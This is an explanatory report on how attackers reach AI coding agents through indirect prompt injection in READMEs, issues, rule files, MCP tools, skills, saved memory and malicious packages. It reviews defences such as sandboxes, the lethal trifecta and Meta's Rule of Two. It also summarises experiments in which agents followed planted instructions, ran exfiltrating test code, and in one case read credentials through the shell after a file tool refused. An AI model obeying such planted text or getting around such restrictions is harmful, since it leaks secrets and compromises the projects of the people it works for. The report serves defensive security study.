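# How attackers can reach AI coding agents through the text they read and the software they install

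## How coding agents work and how they can be misled

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on a computer. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub Copilot. A developer asks for something, such as a fix for a failing test, and the agent searches the code, changes it, runs the tests and reports back. Along the way, it reads a lot of text that its user did not write and often installs software that strangers have published. Someone who controls some of that text or software may be able to steer the agent, which then acts with whatever access its user has given it.

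*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model takes in text and produces text; it cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the ordinary program around it, which gathers the model's input, provides tools, runs the tools the model calls and controls which actions may go ahead. One research system in the comparison needs only roughly 100 lines of code and a single tool, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Most of the extra code in the large systems handles safety, the user interface and ways of adding extensions, and has little to do with solving programming tasks.

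### One turn of work

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through OpenAI's agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. Before sending this request to the model, the harness assembles a long text called the prompt. It contains general instructions on how to behave, a definition of each tool the model can use (including outside tools the user has added), a note on which files and network connections the agent can access, the user's standing instructions, the name of the current folder, and, at the end, the request itself.

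The model outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool. Here it outputs a request to run a command that prints the README, but the command has not run yet. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which sets out a stricter design for harnesses, calls this request a "tool proposal" and defines it as the name of a tool together with concrete arguments. Only the harness can carry out the proposal by reading, writing or executing something, so the harness is the natural place for a check. It may compare the proposal with a list of permissions, validate the arguments or prompt a person to confirm, as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes.

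If the harness allows the command, it runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model may then propose an edit to the README, which the harness also makes. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message for the user without requesting another tool. One turn can include hundreds of these steps.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains that language models keep nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend the task's context every time. Valente wrote a small teaching agent, Ark, whose 18-line central loop asks the model for the next tool, runs it, stores the result and asks again. In Codex, each new prompt within a turn usually begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Once the harness has read the README, the file's text therefore stays in the same prompt as the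 user's request and influences every later decision in that turn, regardless of who wrote it.

### The material around a project

GitHub hosts much of the world's shared code in repositories, which contain a project's files and their history. An issue is a report or request filed with a project, such as a bug report. A pull request is a proposed change to the code. A maintainer, who has the right to change the project, reviews the pull request and then merges or rejects it. On most public projects, anyone with an account can submit issues and pull requests.

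Rule files are a newer kind of project file, with names such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules. The harness loads them as standing instructions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the rule file as the place for project-specific instructions and conventions that the model should have in every session. A typical one might state how to run the tests and format code.

Users can also extend the agent itself. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. One server might let the agent query a database, and another might let it search a company's documents. The server supplies a written description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when to call the tool. A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a particular task. Claude Code shows the model a short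 description of each skill at the start of a session and loads the full text when the model uses it. Both kinds of extension have spread quickly. Barbaste and colleagues found that nine of their eleven systems supported skills and eight supported MCP.

A package is a bundle of reusable code, and a package that a project relies on is called a dependency. Developers usually download packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, which are among the largest. Installing a package often takes a single command, and the installation may run code that the publisher wrote.

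An access token is a string of characters that lets whoever holds it read or change repositories or services. Its permissions determine what the holder can reach, and they can be broad. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud* describes a set-up in which users share the token that GitHub's command-line program already stores on their machine. A session they start can then access any repository that the token can.

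### Why a model can mistake text for an order

Older kinds of software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database, which runs it as a command. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can't treat the text as part of the command.

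David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, that a language model has no such separation between instructions and data. The model predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the tokens so far. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of a file all reach it as one sequence. Any text in that sequence, whether meant as an instruction or as data, affects the model only by making some continuations more likely than others.

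This means people can attack an AI system without having access to it. David C's example is a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model does. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in material the model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. For a coding agent, the material could be a README, an issue or the description of a tool. GitHub lists hidden messages in issues and comments among the known risks of its cloud agent.

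The harness does label its text. Codex marks messages with roles, and the model should give more weight to a system message than to a user's. Vendors also train models to put genuine instructions above text in a document that merely looks like an instruction. These measures make an injection less likely to succeed, but they work through the same prediction that the attacker is trying to influence. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts the security term "confused deputy", which means a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. This argument is based on how models work, and finding out how often a given model will fall for a given trick requires experiments.

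The problem is harder in coding than it is for the recruiter, because project files, unlike a CV, often have a legitimate reason to contain instructions. A README explains how to build the software, an issue may ask for a specific change, and a rule file consists entirely of instructions. An agent that ignored all of these would be of little use. Ark's system prompt, for example, tells the model to follow any instructions that come with the workspace as local guidance. Yet *Authority Is Not a String* treats project files and command output as untrusted, and trusts only the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. It distrusts project files because any contributor to a repository can alter the configuration files inside it, so a rule file can contain either a team's legitimate guidance or a stranger's instructions.

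Writing an injected instruction also requires no technical skill. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, point out that a neutral sentence that presents an extra step as a routine requirement may be enough. A coding agent can run that step, whereas with a simple chatbot, they observe, the harm stays on the screen, where the user can read the bad answer and reject it.

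### Where agents run

How much harm that step can do depends on where the agent is working and what its harness permits there.

On a developer's own machine, the agent can start with nearly all of the developer's access. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run from the terminal. The permission mode determines which actions need approval or get blocked. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode instead, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky, without asking the user.

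OpenAI's *Codex* works differently, according to its documentation. The operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted area that typically covers the current project, and network access is off by default. The agent asks for permission when it needs to go beyond these limits. OpenAI also offers a setting under which the agent never asks, and another that sends eligible requests to a second agent for review instead of the user. Developers often use the term "auto-approve" when an agent may act without a person's confirmation. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers the shell tool that comes with Codex, but tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. Four of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026 had no sandbox, though one of the four is mainly a messaging assistant that passes coding work to other agents.

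An agent that runs in a vendor's cloud works on a separate computer. Claude Code, for example, copies the repository into an isolated virtual machine, works there and pushes its changes to a branch, a parallel version of the code that the user can inspect before merging. By default, the machine can reach common package registries and a list of approved sites. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* explains that GitHub credentials never enter the machine. A proxy outside it attaches them to each request, so a command running inside cannot read them directly.

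GitHub's agent works similarly, in a temporary environment. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says users can also set the agent to start automatically when someone opens an issue. The agent can push to only one branch, and GitHub requires a person to review and merge the result. An agent in the cloud can reach less than one on a laptop, but it still has the project's code and usually some route to the internet.

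The third setting is the continuous integration (CI) pipeline, which runs automated jobs, such as tests, whenever someone proposes a change or files an issue. These jobs often have access to secrets such as passwords and access tokens, because some of them publish software. Projects can now run an agent as one of these jobs. The set-up in Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* relies on permission to read and write the repository's contents, issues and pull requests, and it commonly stores a key for Anthropic's service among the project's secrets. A project can give an individual job narrower permissions.

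Here no one confirms each action, so it matters who can start a run. When an issue or pull request triggers the job, Anthropic's agent by default starts only if the person who triggered it has write access to the repository, although a project can make exceptions. On public repositories, GitHub also withholds secrets from jobs triggered by a pull request from a fork, which is someone else's copy of the project. These rules are sensible, but they do not control whose text the agent reads. For example, a maintainer with full rights can ask it to deal with an issue that a stranger wrote.

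### The ordinary supply-chain attack

Attacks through other people's software long predate coding agents. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component that the target relies on, and the target receives it through normal distribution. In the best-known case, discovered in December 2020, Russian hackers inserted malicious code into updates of Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds, and customers installed the updates as usual. US agencies estimated that about 18,000 organisations were affected, though they had confirmed a deeper compromise at fewer than ten government agencies.

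The same kind of attack takes less effort against open-source projects. An attacker can publish a package under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for people to mistype the popular name, or take over the account of someone who maintains a trusted package. An attacker can also contribute useful changes to a project for months and slip a harmful one in among them. These attacks all require malicious code to be accepted or installed and then run, so defenders can try to catch that code. Reviewers read proposed changes before merging them, registries remove packages found to be harmful, and scanners look for code that resembles known malware.

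With indirect prompt injection, an attacker can write ordinary text instead of malicious code. An agent already running inside the project then supplies the commands, using permissions its user granted for legitimate work. A reviewer who would reject a suspicious script may see nothing wrong with a sentence in a README, and people can post issues without anyone's approval. Attackers can also still use the older method of publishing malicious packages. Agents choose and install packages as part of their work, and they can recommend a malicious one that a careful developer would have rejected.

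## The inputs an outsider can write to and the permissions behind them

A stranger's text can harm a project through a coding agent only if the agent reads the text and also holds a permission worth misusing. Security researchers call everything an attacker can write to or change that can affect what the agent does its "attack surface". *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack surface into six parts by what the attacker controls, but the table uses a longer list to make it easier to see who can write each input. Liu and colleagues mapped the files and services that coding assistants read, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) covers whose agents read what on GitHub. The table combines their findings with Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, and other products differ in the details.

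| Input | Who can write it | Whose agent reads it | When it loads | How the harness treats it | Permissions usually behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| README and other repository files | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they merge | Visitors' and developers' agents | When the agent opens the file | As the output of a tool | The developer's files, shell and stored credentials |
| Issues and comments | On most public projects, anyone with an account | The maintainers' agents | When someone files or assigns the issue, or the agent looks it up | As data, though often also as the task itself | A repository token; in CI often a shell and secrets |
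| Pull requests | On most public projects, anyone with an account | The maintainers' review and CI agents | When someone opens or updates the pull request | As material to review | A token that can comment and sometimes approve; in CI often a shell |
| Rule files | The same people as the README, and authors of rules that users copy from the web | Every agent that works on the project | At the start of a session, or when the agent enters a subfolder | As standing instructions | Everything the session can do |
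| Editor and Git settings | The same people as the README; also the agent, if it can edit them | Mostly the harness, the editor and Git, without the model | When someone opens the project or runs the program | As configuration, sometimes after a trust prompt | Can loosen the agent's permissions or start programs |
| MCP servers and their outputs | The server's publisher, and anyone whose content the server fetches | The agent of whoever connected the server | Descriptions usually at the start, outputs after each call | As tool definitions and tool results | The server's own credentials as well as the session's |
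| Skills and plugins | Their publishers | The agent of whoever installed them | A short description at the start, the full text on use | As instructions the user chose to install | The session's tools, and any scripts in the package |
| Packages | Their publishers | The agent that installs them, which may also read their documentation | On installation, and whenever the code runs | As an ordinary command; the code runs outside the model | Everything the shell can reach |
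| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | The agent of whoever gave it the task | When the agent fetches the page | As the output of a tool | Everything the session can do |
| Saved memory | The agent, from what it has read and heard | The same user's later sessions | At the start of each session | As the agent's own notes | Everything the later session can do |

### How the harness treats each input

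How text reaches the model affects how easily the model can mistake it for an instruction. The model receives a README as tool output in the middle of a task, while a rule file is already in the prompt when the task begins. Anthropic delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and warns that the model may not always follow them. The user's personal rules load before the project's, but neither set overrides the other, and the model may follow either if they conflict. Anyone who can add a sentence to a project's rule file can therefore give the model instructions with the same standing as the user's personal rules.

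Instructions in rule files also stay in a session longer than most inputs. When a session grows too long, Claude Code condenses the conversation and then rereads the project's main rule file from disk, so instructions in that file return in full, while one that came from an issue might be lost. Rule files can also import other files, including the README, which then load with the rules. The first time a project's rule file imports something from outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user for approval, because someone else may have committed the rule file to a shared project. Imports from inside the project don't need approval.

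Ordinary programs act on settings files, so an attacker who targets these files may not need to mislead the model at all. Some harnesses ask the user whether to trust a project before they use its settings, a mechanism Zhu and colleagues call "project trust". It controls whether the harness accepts the configuration, instructions and executable files that came with the repository. In Codex, the user can mark a project as trusted or untrusted. An attacker can use the agent itself to get around this check. Liu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which text somewhere in the project leads the agent to edit a settings file, after which commands run without confirmation. Cloning a repository does not copy its local Git settings, so an outsider usually has to get the agent to change them.

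The publisher of an MCP server writes its tool descriptions, but the tools' outputs may contain text from anyone. A server that fetches GitHub issues will return whatever strangers have written in them, even if its publisher is honest, so checking the publisher's reputation addresses only part of the risk.

Packages are an exception to most of what the table describes, because a malicious package runs as a normal program once an agent has installed it. At that point, the model's ability to recognise suspicious text no longer matters. The harness can check the install command, and a sandbox can limit what the code can access.

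Saved memory is easy to overlook because no outsider writes to it directly. Claude Code keeps notes on the user's preferences, corrections and ongoing work, and this feature is on by default in local sessions. Up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever comes first, load at the start of every conversation. The notes stay on the user's machine until the user or the model edits or deletes them. If a misleading issue causes the model to record a false "project convention", the text reaches later sessions as the agent's own note, without identifying the outsider it came from. Users can open and edit the notes but may not think to check them.

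### Who writes, and whose agent reads

Nakibly and Babo point out that an attack through a README reverses the roles in an attack through an issue. Maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, for example when a developer asks a coding assistant to build a library into another program, so the likely victim is the visitor. Such an attack normally requires a maintainer who is willing to harm the project's own users, or an outsider who has got a change past the maintainers or taken over an account. An attacker can also start a new project, but then has to attract visitors.

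When a stranger opens an issue, the maintainers' agents read it, so the likely victim is the project. The attacker needs only an account, not a reputation, an accepted contribution or visitors. The agent is also more likely to have permissions the attacker can use. Nakibly and Babo distinguish four kinds of agent on GitHub. Triage agents sort and label new issues. Review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. CI agents run inside automated jobs with a shell, and their environment often includes tokens and secrets. Coding agents read issues, pull requests and files to write changes. Projects commonly give all four kinds a GitHub token, and anyone with an account can trigger many of them by opening an issue.

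GitHub does not display HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source, but most agents receive the raw text, including these comments. A maintainer can therefore read an issue carefully, see only an ordinary bug report, and hand it to an agent that receives several more sentences. Nakibly and Babo found that attacks hidden this way were rare, appearing in about one in 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments.

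They describe this as a "confused deputy" setting, in which the deputy is the maintainers' agent. The stranger has no right to change the code, so GitHub would refuse a direct request. The agent's request carries the project's token, which allows the change, so GitHub makes it. Nothing in the request records that the idea came from a stranger's issue.

Access control was designed to check whether the holder of a credential may do something. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions someone has authorised, and that security teams must also verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. This is hard for a triage agent because it acts for the maintainers in response to text written by a stranger, and the maintainers usually want it to deal with the stranger's request.

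### Why the combination matters

If nobody can reliably stop a model from following injected text, the alternative is to limit the harm when it does. The best-known version of this argument is *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* by Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". He uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who places an instruction in the untrusted content can have the agent fetch the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of these capabilities stops this attack.

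Users often combine all three without noticing. Willison criticizes the Model Context Protocol for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, when each tool may look harmless. A tool for reading email supplies both private data and text from strangers. A single server can also provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues, look inside private repositories and create pull requests that could leak the private data.

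Vendors had fixed most of the earlier cases that Willison collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Sending data out is often the easiest capability to restrict, but data can leave in many ways. Any tool that makes a web request can carry data in the address it requests, and so can an image that loads or a link that a user clicks. A list of permitted sites helps only if none of them can receive the data. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the security company PromptArmor found in January 2026 that files could leave Anthropic's Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which was on the permitted list. Coding agents are particularly difficult to restrict because they normally need some internet access to install packages.

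The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent may delete a database, approve a bad pull request or add a vulnerability to the code without accessing private data or sending anything to the attacker. Willison (2025) acknowledged this in *Prompt injection* and welcomed a broader proposal from Meta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also lists three properties an agent can have: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering anything that persists, such as a file, database or account. Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of the three properties in any one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should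 approve its actions.

One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that runs code across a company's internal systems. Because the agent needs to access and change those systems, Meta would remove the untrustworthy inputs by filtering everything it reads by author. People would review the cases where the filter blocked something legitimate. This might work inside a company, where most authors are employees, although the filter would also have to handle packages from public registries. It cannot work for an agent whose job is to answer strangers' issues, so that agent has to give up one of the other two properties or work under supervision.

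Within days, Willison objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every overlap of two properties "safe". He argued that an agent combining untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that the sensitive-systems property covers every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without it can change things only in places like a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but someone still has to decide whether a project's labels, draft changes or test results count as "sensitive".

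The rule applies to one session at a time, but coding agents carry text from one session to the next. An agent working in a sandbox on untrusted text might write a line into a rule file or its saved memory. A later session could start with that line in its prompt and with access to production systems, while the developer may assume that its inputs are trusted. To apply the rule correctly, the developer has to track where each stored text came from. Notes an agent wrote while reading untrusted text should also count as untrusted. Code can cause delayed harm too. Liu and colleagues observed that an agent without a terminal could still put malicious calls into source files, which the developer would later run.

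Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent mistakes an agent makes without any attacker, or misleading answers that result from an injection. Meta also says the rule fails if a user approves a warning without reading it. This is a serious weakness for coding agents, because a typical one has all three properties and so depends on supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look at plans much more closely than at individual commands.

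Anthropic's answer was auto mode, which uses a background classifier and became the default on several plans in August 2026. Willison agreed that this was better than constant prompts but doubted that it would stop every attack. Suppose the documentation of a third-party package says that running the tests requires another package, and that second package steals data. The command to install it looks like thousands of legitimate ones, so a classifier would probably find nothing to flag. Willison therefore preferred to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that an attacker could use to do harm.

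### Counting the pairs

Suppose an agent reads a project's README, its issues, web pages and the output of an MCP server, all of which outsiders can write to. The agent can also read the developer's private files, change the project's code and send data over the internet. Text in any of the four inputs could lead the agent to misuse any of these three permissions, so the developer has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of input and permission to defend, such as issues and access to private files.

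If the developer removes the permission to send data, four of the twelve pairs disappear, no matter what an attacker writes or how easily the model is misled. Removing web pages as an input eliminates three. A filter that scans issues for suspicious text eliminates none, although it may make an attack through three of the pairs less likely.

A new MCP server often adds both an input and a permission, such as reading and posting messages in a company's chat. If an agent has four inputs and three permissions, installing one such server gives it five inputs and four permissions, which raises the number of input-permission pairs from 12 to 20.

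Counting pairs is only a planning aid, because some pairs are far more dangerous than others and some attacks need two permissions together. To steal a private file, for example, an attacker needs the agent to both read the file and send it. If the agent can't send it, the theft fails from all four inputs, though the attacker could still damage the code. A permission is removed only if no other tool provides it. In a November 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor, which Willison describes, Google's Antigravity would not open a file of credentials with its file-reading tools, but then used the shell to read it.

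### One issue, two agents

Someone could submit the same issue to two projects that use the same model. The issue would describe a crash in the usual way and include a sentence presenting an extra step as part of the project's normal procedure.

At the first project, a triage agent handles new issues. The harness gives the model the issue's title and text and a single tool, which adds a label from a fixed list. It does not give the model the GitHub token. If the model follows the misleading sentence, it may try to run a command, but the harness has no tool for that, so the command doesn't run. The attacker can obtain at most a wrong label. That can still matter, because a report of a real security flaw might be marked as a duplicate and the maintainers might not look at it for weeks. Once they notice, they can correct the label in a few seconds.

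This limit depends on what labels do at the project. If the maintainers have set up another automated job that starts when a certain label appears, the triage agent can start that job by choosing the label. The agent would then in effect have some of the job's permissions, and the maintainers would need to count them among the agent's own.

The second project runs its agent in a CI job, with a shell and an access token that can write to the repository. The model reads the same sentence and outputs a command. Nobody is watching the job, so the harness runs the command if its rules allow it, and the model can continue from the output. The shell can read secrets stored in the job's environment. The agent could post them in a public comment, send them to an outside server, or use the token to change code that the project's users will later install. Deleting the comment would not help much, because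 someone may have already copied the secret. The maintainers would have to replace every credential the job could read and check every change made with the token.

Suppose the model follows such a sentence one time in ten. Ten such issues would produce, on average, one wrong label at the first project and one compromised repository at the second. The attack success rate is 10% at both projects, but it doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack does, which the maintainers would want to know.

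### A review of 78 studies

Published success rates need the same caution. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a January 2026 review of 78 studies, reports that attacks succeed against current defences more than 85% of the time when the attackers adapt to them. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence works and keeps changing the attack until it gets through.

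The review's most useful contribution is to classify attacks by how they arrive, what form they take, and whether they persist or spread. An attack may arrive directly from the person typing, indirectly through material such as a README or a web page, or through the protocol that connects tools, for example when an MCP server changes its behaviour after the user has approved it. It may take the form of ordinary text, code whose meaning misleads the model, or an image or recording. It may happen once, leave something behind that works again later, or spread to other projects and agents. An instruction in a shared rule file that causes the agent to change its own settings would be indirect, textual and persistent. Many attacks fit several categories, so Maloyan and Namiot intend the categories for describing the parts of an attack.

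They also rank attackers by capability. The least capable can only place content in issues, pull requests, code comments or web pages. A more capable attacker can publish MCP servers, skills or extensions, and the most capable can intercept network traffic. The first two kinds of attacker can write to nearly every input in the table.

The 85% figure is much less useful. Maloyan and Namiot ran no replications and took their success rates mainly from three sources. Their review also gives the number of attack techniques as both 42 and 31, and the number of defences as both 18 and 12. It uses "more than 85%" a second time for a different measure, the share of attack types that worked on at least one of several platforms, even if they failed on all the others.

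The main source on adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. The gap comes from how the defences were tested. Two of them were prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps to its task, and spotlighting, which uses special markers to distinguish trusted text from the rest. Against these two, a benchmark's fixed list of attacks had success rates as low as 1%. Nasr and colleagues then used a program that proposed attacks, scored the results and improved the best ones, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.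 They also held a competition with over 500 participants, who broke every defence in that part of the study.

Some of the review's numbers do not match this source. The review gives 89% for a detector called PIGuard, but the original study's chart, as Willison reproduces it, shows 71%. For Google's Model Armor, the review gives 78% and the chart shows 90%. Two of the six defences in the review's comparison are not among the 12 in the chart.

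Even with the numbers corrected, an average would combine results that measure very different things. Some of the 12 defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user, not an outsider, tries to get forbidden material out of the model. Others are meant to stop prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence roughly as its developers had, so success meant a harmful answer in one test, a fixed phrase on the screen in another and a harmful action by an agent in a third. They warn that the numbers may not be comparable across defences. They also allowed themselves a great deal of computing power, and in some settings full access to the model, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their tests therefore don't measure how much effort a real attacker would need.

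Their results are good evidence that a defence which stops a fixed list of known attacks may fail against someone who keeps trying. They do not measure how likely an issue filed tomorrow is to take over a particular coding agent, which depends on the model, the harness, the agent's permissions, and how many attempts the attacker gets before someone notices. Several of these can change within months. Maloyan and Namiot rated Claude Code the least vulnerable of five products, partly because it required confirmation for its tools. Later that year, by Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with those confirmations switched off.

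## Experiments with tampered repository files and rule files

Researchers measure how often an agent acts on tampered material by copying a real project onto an isolated machine, altering one of its files, giving the agent an ordinary, harmless task and recording what it does. The simulated attacker controls only the altered file. Published attack success rates range from zero to 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in test setup.

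### Instructions in rule files and READMEs

Developers often download rule files that other people have shared. Security researchers had already shown, with an attack they named the Rules File Backdoor, that such files can carry harmful instructions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Your AI, My Shell*, using a system called AIShellJack. They took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a real open-source project. They adapted their attacks from a public library of scripts that companies use to check whether their security software detects intruders. Each script corresponds to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. The resulting 314 test attacks covered 70 techniques. The researchers described each attack in neutral technical language, added the descriptions to the rule files, and asked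 the agent to reorganise the project's code according to the rules.

The agents were Cursor, a code editor built around AI, and GitHub Copilot inside the editor Visual Studio Code. Liu and colleagues set both to run every command without asking. They ran Cursor in Auto mode, which picks the model itself, and for comparison ran each editor with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models in May 2025. Anthropic and Google have since replaced both models, but the April 2026 revision of the paper, which first appeared in September 2025, still reports results with them.

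In Auto mode, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On the one project where Liu and colleagues compared all the combinations of model and editor, both Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much easier to mislead in Cursor than in Copilot. Attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate was about 75% in Cursor (the paper includes both 73.9% and 76.8%) and 41.1% in Copilot. The researchers recorded only the commands and the changed code, so they could not establish why the editors differed.

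The 84% also depends on a generous definition of success. An attack counted as successful if a command the agent ran overlapped with the expected one by at least a fifth. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and nearly always agreed with the automatic verdict, but they found that only 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole malicious action. Some attacks would also do little harm by themselves. Fifty-six of the 314 only gathered information about the computer or its network, and these succeeded 91.1% of the time in Auto mode. Attacks that sent data to an outsider succeeded 55.6% of the time, but there were only nine of them.

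Liu and colleagues varied the wording of 20 of the attacks. When they rephrased the user's request, between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded each time. The wording of the planted instruction mattered far more, with one version succeeding in 19 of the 20 cases and another in none. The headline rate therefore applies to one persuasive template, and a less persuasive one would have succeeded far less often. When the planted text asked the agent to write the harmful step into the project's code instead of running it in the terminal, 277 of 314 runs produced a file that contained it.

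Instructions placed in a README can also work. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark built from 500 real READMEs. A commercial agent that operates a whole computer sent private data to the attacker in up to 85% of attempts. Results were similar across projects in five programming languages and three positions within the file, and the agent also followed links from the README to further instructions. None of the 15 people in the user study detected the planted text. Like AIShellJack's 84%, the 85% is the highest rate of any configuration, and a coding agent might behave differently from this general-purpose one.

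Planted rules can also steer an agent towards a package the attacker has published. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with eight agent frameworks and 13 models.

### Harmful code in tests and build files

An attacker who can change a project's files can plant executable code instead of instructions, so the attack doesn't depend on the model following malicious instructions. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Payload* with code that read a file on the machine and sent it to a server the researchers controlled. They counted an attack as successful only if the data arrived, which is a much stricter test than AIShellJack's.

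The CIPR benchmark, released in August 2026, uses 20 open-source repositories in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. In the main experiment, the researchers gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, full permission to act and asked it to set up the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature. They also varied the wording of the request, the skills and rules that came with it, and whether the harmful code was in plain view or in a separate script. The experiment had 1,920 runs, about 480 for each task.

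| Task | Data reached the attacker | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The highest rate is 5.3 times the lowest. Zhu and colleagues describe the difference as 4.5-fold, which does not match their own figures.

A developer who ran those tests by hand would also have run the harmful code. The 45.5% figure therefore mostly measures how often the agent executed the file before noticing anything wrong, and it is weak evidence about whether text can mislead a model. When the agent was fixing a bug, it worked more selectively and often never ran the file. But it was hardly more vigilant, since it warned the user in only 1.3% of those runs.

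The difference between running tests and setting up a project is harder to interpret. In runs without extra skills or rules where Codex had read the planted file, Zhu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time when the task was to run the tests and 26.4% when it was to set up the project. Codex also warned the user far less often in the test runs. The researchers suggest that the agent inspects build files as settings but treats test files as things to execute. That may be right, but the harmful code was in a build file for the set-up task and in a test file for the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the file. An odd step may also be easier to spot in a build file.

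For a third of the runs, the researchers added security rules to the ordinary skills, such as a ban on executing unverified code. Warnings rose from 10.1% to 14.8%. Successful attacks fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. According to Zhu and colleagues, the warning often came after the code had run. An agent can obey a rule to report suspicious code and still lose the data, unless the harness stops the command when the warning appears. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a survey of real rule files, found security instructions in only about one in seven.

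Short, vague requests had a slightly lower attack rate than plain ones, 20.5% against 25.8%. Zhu and colleagues give two contradictory explanations. In their main results, they propose that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly, so it discovers the harmful code. In a later case study, they argue that a vague request makes the agent do less, so it never reaches the code. In the project they use as an example, Codex made 37 tool calls after the vague request, compared with 52 after the plain one, and ran fewer tests.

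The other figures support the second explanation. If the agent had explored more, it should have read the planted file more often and raised more warnings, but it did neither. It also completed fewer tasks, 54.7% compared with 62.3%. Being vague is therefore a weak precaution, because the agent apparently avoided some attacks by leaving work undone.

### What the attacker asks for

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) compared three aims an attacker might have. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one instruction in it at a time. The first told the agent to write code that would expose the user's private key, a credential for logging in to other machines. The second told it to install an outdated package with known vulnerabilities, and the third told it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. They ran each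 case ten times, with the Claude models in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex.

| Model | Exposed the private key | Installed the outdated package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

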